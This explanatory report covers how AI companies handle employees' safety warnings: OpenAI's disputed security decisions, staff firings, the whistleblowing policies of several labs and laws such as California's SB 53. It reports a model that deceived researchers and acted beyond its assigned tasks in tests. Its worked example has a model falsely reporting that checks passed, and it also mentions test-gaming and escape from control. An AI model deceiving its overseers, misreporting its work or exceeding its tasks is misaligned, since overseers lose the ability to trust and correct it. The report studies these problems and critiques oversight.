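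The reporters saw the messages, so this part of the account does not depend on anyone's memory. The claim that OpenAI then took no extra precautions comes from the two employees, who weren't authorized to talk to the press. In Business Standard's reprint of the article's opening, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the reporters write that the executives "ignored" the pair, but the executives did answer, and they said no. The employees recognized the problem and reported it to people with authority, so the warning failed at the decision stage.

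The published details aren't enough to place the emails in the timeline above. The employees warned about weak monitoring, possibly before any agent left a note. The executives were discussing release dates, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was never meant for release. The emails therefore don't show that leaders dismissed a warning about this particular danger, though they do show that leaders turned down a request for better monitoring, which is a large part of what OpenAI promised after the attack.

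OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. According to 凤凰网, he did not address the emails themselves. Pointing to internal channels is a weak answer here because the two employees had already reached the executives without one.

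The employees said their colleagues had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that the company either did nothing or moved too slowly. They also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, while chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved. If so, one of the people weighing such warnings was also responsible for running the company. A president has more authority than a security engineer to stop a test, but also more reason to care about when the product comes out.

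### How OpenAI received reports from outsiders

Some outside researchers had trouble getting OpenAI's attention during the same months. In September, Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw through OpenAI's official program for reporting vulnerabilities. An attacker who had already broken into someone's device could use the flaw to read that person's ChatGPT conversations. By Wardle's account, his report sat untouched until he wrote to friends at OpenAI and to Stuckey, who responded promptly and got it to the right engineers. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid his team $500.

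OpenAI had people who understood the report and were willing to act on it, but the official intake process didn't get it to them. Wardle reached them anyway because he knew whom to write to. A stranger or a new employee with the same evidence might have given up.

Researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and Stuckey, the official in charge of security, disparaged their efforts in a chat channel they could read. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Pusateri thanked the researchers and said the company acts on such reports immediately. The payment and apology were better than nothing, but Stuckey's insult could discourage future reports.

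### A launch that test results stopped

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to launch in October. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Both articles summarize a Wall Street Journal report.

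OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, but these accounts don't identify them or whoever made the final decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses new models and advises the leadership, could have been involved, as could the committee of its foundation's board that oversees safety.

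This warning had some advantages over the one in June. OpenAI tests its models before release, so somebody was waiting for the results, and a launch doesn't happen unless somebody approves it. The June responders had to stop a hacking test that was already running, based on an alert that nobody had planned for.

The timing also made the successor easier to cancel. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny over Hugging Face, and the week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after the latest safeguards failed. It had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new product to sell. The case shows that researchers' results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the company were behind its competitors and had nothing else to release.

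Outsiders also can't tell how often this happens. OpenAI announced the cancellation, but it would have much less reason to announce releasing a model over its researchers' objections.

### Three dismissals

Days after the cancellation, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

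The three fired employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In a four-page letter on October 8, they denied both leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

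Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not.

Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) gives the company's reason as a "breach of trust". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts on this evidence. An employer that finds a real violation by a critic might enforce the rule only because the critic is a nuisance, or it might have fired anyone who did the same thing. It would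 help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar violations.

Korbak's position was awkward even if everyone acted in good faith. Like the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA, he worked for the company while dealing with people who were supposed to check its work. Outside investigators need an insider like him, as inspectors did at Theranos. If the company hasn't written down what he may share, he has to guess, and he may not find out that he guessed wrong until the company takes his badge.

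The letter describes current employees as "afraid to speak". The three people who wrote it have a grievance and can't speak for everyone still at OpenAI. But their dismissal could frighten colleagues whether or not it was justified, much like the missed promotion in Morrison and Milliken's example. OpenAI's staff know that two of the three had just investigated the company's worst incident. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep the details private, but while it does, employees have to work out for themselves what is safe to say.

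### Unnamed sources

In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Several former employees were not surprised, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

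Those concerns were about how OpenAI protected itself, and a company can test its models well even if it is careless about securing its meeting rooms. But the concerns make it less likely that employees began to worry only when the company grew quickly after ChatGPT.

Anonymous sources are often the only way to learn about such warnings, because people who talk to reporters risk their jobs. But employees whose managers listened to them have little reason to call a newspaper, so these accounts, like the records of disasters, can't show what share of concerns a company dismisses. Reporters also leave out details that would identify a source, and in a small technical team, an engineer may need those details to judge whether the warning was sound.

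The emails seen by The New York Times are stronger evidence because they record what the employees asked for and what the executives answered. But they are only one exchange, so they can't show how the same executives dealt with other requests. OpenAI could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing the concerns about testing that employees raised in the first half of 2026, with names removed, and the date and content of each reply.

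## Where an employee can take a worrying evaluation result

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in eleven days, and one of its evaluators has just finished testing whether the model reports its own work accurately. She gave it 200 tasks, such as fixing a bug and then checking the repair, and compared its final report on each with a log of what it did. The model misreported its actions in six runs. In one, it wrote that the repaired program had passed every check, though it had never run the checks. The previous model misreported its actions in one run out of 200.

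The employee works in California for a company big enough to fall under the state's AI law. As far as she knows, nobody has broken a rule.

### What six runs can prove

The new model misreported 3% of the time, but with only 200 runs, the 95% interval stretches from roughly 1% to 6%. The predecessor's measured rate was 0.5%, but its true rate could easily be anything from almost zero to about 3%, so the two ranges overlap.

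The gap between the models could also be due to chance. If both misreport equally often, each of the seven bad runs was about as likely to come from one model as from the other, and a split of six to one or more uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

More runs at the same rates would give a much clearer answer:

| Runs of each model | New model | Predecessor | Chance of so large a gap if the true rates are equal |
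|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 (about 1% to 6%) | 1 (about 0% to 3%) | 12% |
| 1,000 | 30 (about 2% to 4%) | 5 (about 0.2% to 1.2%) | Less than 0.003% |

She needs 800 more runs of each model, which would take four days at 400 runs a day. The rates may not hold. If the new model had 10 misreports in 1,000 runs and the old one had 5, she still wouldn't know whether the new model was worse.

She can do some quicker checks first. The calculation treats the runs as independent, so if five of the six misreports came from one badly worded task, the problem is mostly with that task. And if software compares the reports with the logs and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, about two of her six are false alarms. Reading the six logs to check might take an hour.

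Even with 1,000 runs, she would learn only how often the model misreports in this test, not how much harm the misreports would do or whether the model behaves the same way with customers.

### OpenAI's separate route for safety concerns

At OpenAI, her result would fall under the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which runs to 13 pages and replaced a three-page version in January. The policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns, which it defines as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in alignment work or launch processes and emerging risks from new capabilities. She could therefore report her six runs without accusing anyone of misconduct.

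| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who handles it | An investigator | Compliance staff, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
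| Target times | Acknowledgment in 2 business days, an update within 30 days | None stated |
| Possible results | Discipline or a change of policy | No further step, or escalation to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion because judging a safety concern "can be a high context endeavor". This is a fair reason, since Compliance staff can't be expected to know whether six misreports in 200 runs are alarming, and the people who can judge that are mostly on the teams building and testing the model. But employees can go to Compliance at any time, without waiting for discussion to fail, and the Integrity Line lets staff ask an anonymous reporter questions without learning the reporter's identity.

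OpenAI specifies that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that a decision "has been or is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement" and stop there. This kind of review could have caught the failure before Challenger, when the launch officials hadn't heard of the engineers' objections. It is much weaker when the decision-makers have the facts and judge them badly, because the reviewer checks who took part and what they were told. The review also depends on what counts as enough information. If the launch team's slide shows that the model described its work accurately in 97% of runs, someone in Compliance could reasonably think the leaders have seen the result.

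Outside critics have focused on independence and appeals. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the older policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had met eight of them at least in part, including three of the five it considered critical. One improvement was giving Compliance a larger role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticized the old arrangement, in which reports went through the legal team that would also have to defend the company.

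AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and executives, or whether the experts it consults come from inside the company. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to appeal and no direct path to the board committee. If Compliance asks the launch team for an expert opinion, the evaluator may get the same answer she had before she went to Compliance. The Boeing engineer who asked about a faulty sensor probably would have too.

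AIWI counts the target times among the policy's main improvements, but OpenAI promises them only for misconduct. For a safety concern, it promises to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has ended, but sets no date. An intentional breach of the company's AI safety rules counts as misconduct, so a report that a colleague deliberately skipped a required test would get a timetable. The evaluator can't make that accusation, so her report gets no timetable.

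### Anthropic's route for breaches of its own framework

In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy covering reports that it has not complied with its safety framework. A safety framework sets out which evaluation results require a halt or particular safeguards. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that reports of other violations go through unpublished internal policies. Staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, a hotline company. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

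The current framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out a more detailed procedure for these reports than OpenAI does for safety concerns. The recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate.

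The evaluator would have difficulty showing that her result is a breach. A model misreporting its work 3% of the time is not a breach by itself, though it would be one, for example, to leave that result out of a risk report that is supposed to include it. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its whistleblowing rules also cover credible concerns when no specific policy has been broken. But the internal policy that presumably contains this promise is not public, so outsiders don't know what would happen to such a concern.

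### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's public code of conduct lists channels for concerns and forbids retaliation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, Google described stronger arrangements than any competitor did. Google said its policy covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken, its whistleblowing function includes AI experts, and employees get a final outcome within 90 days. If Google misses a deadline, the employee may go to its leaders or to a regulator. Apart from the wait of up to 90 days, this would be an excellent system for the evaluator if it works as Google described.

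Meta also keeps its policy internal. In 2026 it told the institute that it was developing a protocol for reports that it had broken its AI safety framework or that a catastrophic risk was endangering the public. These reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Senior technical people should have the expertise to assess the reports, but a Chief AI Officer presumably also wants the models released. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, undermined its written protections. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach. Her case involves a memoir rather than a test result, but that difference might not reassure an evaluator.

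xAI disclosed the least of the three. In the late 2025 survey, the only reportable concerns it listed were violations of laws and regulations. It allows anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. The evaluator's six runs would not qualify unless she could connect them to a law.

### Scores for policies nobody has seen working

The Future of Life Institute rates each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and the company's survey answers. The late 2025 figures come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

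| Company | Policy public? | Overall, late 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigation process, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For breaches of its framework | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Google | Only a general code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Meta | Only a general code of conduct | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Mistral and Alibaba scored 0.5 in July, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

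These scores are good enough to separate xAI from Anthropic, but not Anthropic from Google. Google told the institute in 2026 that its whistleblowing arrangements had not changed, yet its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6, so some of the increase probably comes from the scoring. Google also received 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had told the institute that it does. OpenAI received full marks for deadlines that don't apply to safety concerns. The institute gives 0 wherever it has no information, so a low score can mean that a policy is either bad or undisclosed.

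None of these companies regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a tracker of six developers, marks all of them "No" for outcome transparency. The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies and gave each a 0 for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic has come closest. It has committed to monitoring its reporting policy, and it informally shared some usage information during a review with METR, according to AIWI.

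AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI companies may receive so few reports that a detailed table would identify the reporters, but they could still publish the total number of reports and the share that led to a change.

Without figures, the best evidence on whether employees trust the channels comes from AIWI's interviews and an anonymous survey. AIWI found that many insiders did not know or understand their company's system. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't give the number of respondents, and people worried about their employer are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so this evidence can't show how common distrust is.

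### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

METR (2026) explains the law in a guide for AI company staff. A California-based employee responsible for assessing or managing risk has special protection if she has reasonable cause to believe her employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her supervisor, or a colleague who also works on risk and has authority to deal with the problem. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,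 or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

California protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law. This includes reports that a release would break the company's published safety framework, because SB 53 makes the promises in that framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

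Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for risk staff. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the requirement that the company give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken in response. The company must also brief its officers and directors on these disclosures every quarter. AIWI found neither duty in OpenAI's policy, though the company may be doing both without saying so there.

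How well the law protects the evaluator depends on how she can honestly describe her result:

| What she reports | Protection in California |
|---|---|
| The release would break a promise in the published safety framework | Yes |
| The company has misled the public about a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| The model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | Yes, because assessing risk is her job |
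| The model misreported its work in 6 of 200 runs, and she doesn't know why | Doubtful |
| Misreports will cost customers money, but nowhere near $1 billion | Not under SB 53, unless they involve a breach of some law |

The fourth row describes her case. Six odd runs suggest a danger that is neither specific nor clearly substantial, and she knows of no broken promise. She also can't count on the law to make her company report the result to the state. Companies must report within 15 days if a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls, but Kodama and Chen point out that this excludes behavior in tests designed to bring out deception.

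Two whistleblower lawyers argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the law leaves most AI workers unprotected and does not explicitly let them recover lost income. The lawyers' clients would benefit from a broader law, but the lawyers are right that the threshold for protection is very high. Their claim that the law forbids companies to bar employees from speaking publicly is less convincing, because the provision that Kodama and Chen quote protects disclosures to authorities, supervisors and certain colleagues, and does not mention the press. OpenAI (2026) still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

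### Europe, Illinois and Congress

If the evaluator's contract were governed by EU law, she would have had enforceable protection since August 2026, when the EU's whistleblowing directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. She could report to the European AI Office through an online tool. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for AI have also agreed not to retaliate against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta. European employees can go public only in limited circumstances, such as when there is imminent danger or an authority has failed to act in time.

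A law much like California's takes effect in Illinois on January 1, 2027. It also protects disclosures of violations of the act and doesn't specify who may receive them, so it may cover reports to the press, according to METR.

METR's guide, updated in July 2026, lists no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026. The bill would cover employees and contractors who report inside or outside the company. A worker who proved retaliation could get their job back, with back pay and damages, and companies could not use confidentiality or arbitration agreements to block these remedies.

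The bill would help people in states without their own laws, but it might not cover the evaluator's result, because it also refers to a "substantial and specific danger". Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that tests based on public health or existing laws could miss unfamiliar risks, such as an AI's powers of persuasion. A model that misdescribes its own work also seems to be a risk that such tests could miss.

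### Eleven days

The evaluator's company can meet all these deadlines and still answer her after the release. SB 53 requires an update every month, and OpenAI's 30-day target is no faster. She has to set her own timetable:

| Days left | What she does |
|---|---|
| 11 | Reads the six logs and compares the result with the safety framework |
| 10 | Sends a memo to the person who can delay the release, and starts the extra runs |
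| 6 | Sends that person the new results |
| 5 | Expects a written answer |
| 4 | Takes the matter elsewhere if she hasn't had one |

*Comparing the result with the framework* comes first because people tend not to report what they don't recognize as reportable. Hospital administrators gave this as the main reason for missing reports. The framework is the closest thing an AI company has to a list of what staff must report, but it may not settle whether a particular result belongs on that list. Anthropic's, for example, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and says this argument will probably come to rely partly on evidence that the models lack a tendency to deceive users. Anthropic gives no percentage at which a model fails, and it does not commit to following these industry-wide recommendations if competitors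 don't.

With a framework like that, the evaluator can't claim that 3% is over the limit, but she can ask whether anyone is relying on the model's honesty to argue that the release is safe. If so, her result weakens that argument, and the company may have to revise a document it is legally bound to follow. She should also find out whether the company has promised any test or report it hasn't completed.

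*The memo* should be short and hard to soften:

> In 6 of 200 runs, the new model reported work it had not done. Its predecessor did so in 1 of 200. The difference could be chance. I am running each model 800 more times and will have results six days before the release. Please hold the release until you have read them. If you decide not to, please tell me why in writing.

She has put the counts in the first two sentences, where a manager would have to delete them on purpose. She admits that the evidence is weak before anybody else can point it out. She asks only that someone wait for a result that will arrive in time, which is less than Thiokol's engineers asked for. When Rodney Rocha made a similarly modest request for pictures of Columbia's wing, managers mistook it for curiosity, so she states which decision depends on the runs.

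It would help to agree beforehand on what the new results would mean. For example, the company might agree to delay the release if it can be confident that the new model misreports more than 1% of the time. Thirty misreports in 1,000 would then lead to a delay, and ten would not. If nobody picks a figure until the results are in, a team with a deadline will be tempted to pick one that lets it go ahead.

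The evaluator should address her memo to someone who can delay the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk reports and on the release plans that follow from them. At other companies, it may be harder to find out who decides. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives, and it recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. The evaluator should usually send the memo through her manager, with a copy to the decision-maker, since going around a manager who would have helped makes an enemy for no reason. But she should check that the decision-maker received it, since Boeing's chief project engineer hadn't heard about a test pilot's slow response when he approved the MCAS redesign.

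A *written disposition*, the recorded answer she asked for, lets her check the company's reasoning, and a wrong reason is easier to catch than a wrong conclusion. If the company answers that monitoring software will catch any misreports after release, she can ask whether the software compares the model's reports with its logs or only looks for dangerous requests. If it does compare them, and the company can withdraw the model within hours, releasing on schedule may be sensible even though she disagrees. OpenAI is right to tell its staff that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

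### If no answer comes

With four days left and no reply, the quickest next step is Compliance or the anonymous channel. The evaluator should put the release date in the first line, because her report may otherwise go into the normal queue. She can ask for an expert who doesn't work on the launch. She probably won't stay anonymous for long, since only a few people have seen the 200 runs. But she has already signed a memo about them that shows what she raised and when, which may help her if the company later retaliates.

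Reporting to the authorities is much harder to justify at this stage. California's attorney general can receive a report, but a state office is unlikely to assess an ambiguous test in four days, and the employee's legal protection is doubtful. Reporting becomes easier to justify if she learns that the company has removed her result from a report it must publish, or has skipped a test it promised. She could then report a violation and give the authorities documents to prove it. The employees at Theranos were in a similar position, since failed controls were on record and leaders already knew.

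An employee should talk to a lawyer before going outside the company, and preferably before using a formal channel inside it. AIWI warns that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't by itself show that reporting internally is riskier, because the SEC's figures suggest that most whistleblowers start inside their company, so they would make up most retaliation cases anyway. But the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers financial wrongdoing, doesn't protect an employee from retaliation if she tells only her employer, whereas California also protects certain internal reports.

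AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The evaluator could describe a hypothetical model with the error rates she measured and ask whether the gap would worry them. Their answer would be independent, unlike a second opinion from the launch team.

### Where the older cases stop being a guide

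The earlier cases come from industries with physical products, written standards and long schedules. An AI evaluator works under quite different conditions, a few of which make her job easier.

GM's ignition switch failed a written torque specification, and the control samples at Theranos had known values. No comparable number exists for how often a model may misreport its work, and people could reasonably disagree about whether some of the six runs are lies, mistakes or sloppy wording. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that companies' frameworks often lack numerical thresholds. Without such thresholds, an evaluator who is right about the facts can still be unable to show that they matter.

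On the other hand, she can repeat her test 800 times in a few days, which Thiokol's engineers could not do with cold shuttle launches. Older industries often had to rely on judgment to decide whether a result was due to chance. AI companies can often settle the question with more runs, and a manager who refuses them needs a better reason than cost. More runs won't help if the test itself is misleading, though. A model that behaves well because it recognizes the test can do so in all 1,000 runs, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

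The short schedule weakens the comparison more. An 11-day period contains at most nine business days. Even the US nuclear regulator's new, faster target for handling a dissent is at least 11 business days, and the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. If a company copied NASA's or the regulator's procedure exactly, a fair hearing would start before the release and end after it. To be of any use, the procedure would need a rule about what happens to the release while the hearing is under way.

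Managers at AI companies may also see many more warnings. Suppose a company compares each new model with its predecessor on 100 measures of behavior. Even if nothing had changed, about 12 measures would show a gap as improbable as the evaluator's. Some of those gaps would favor the new model, but a manager could still receive several false alarms before each release and would learn to discount alarming results. The evaluator therefore has good reason to repeat the test before asking for a long delay. A gap as large as 30 to 5 in 1,000 runs would almost never appear by chance, even among 100 measures.

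The research on silence also applies less directly to the evaluator, because the company pays her to find problems. Most employees in those studies had to step outside their normal work to raise a problem, and many feared that colleagues would call them troublemakers. The evaluator needs much less courage to report six bad runs than Steven Oakley needed to call GM's stalling cars a safety issue. California's general whistleblower law also applies even when reporting is part of the job.

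When an employee reports problems every week, colleagues can easily mistake her warning for routine output. They may note it in a spreadsheet and move on, so her memo has to ask for a decision. She is also likely to lose the courage to press the issue once doing so is no longer part of her job. Sending the first result is ordinary work, but writing again after a senior manager has said no is dissent, and she then faces much the same risks as a dissenting engineer at Boeing or NASA.

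SB 53 likewise gives its special protection to people whose job is to manage risk, although other employees may notice a problem first. A software engineer who sees strange messages on a server is not an evaluator, so if the messages break no law, she has to rely on the company's promise not to punish her.
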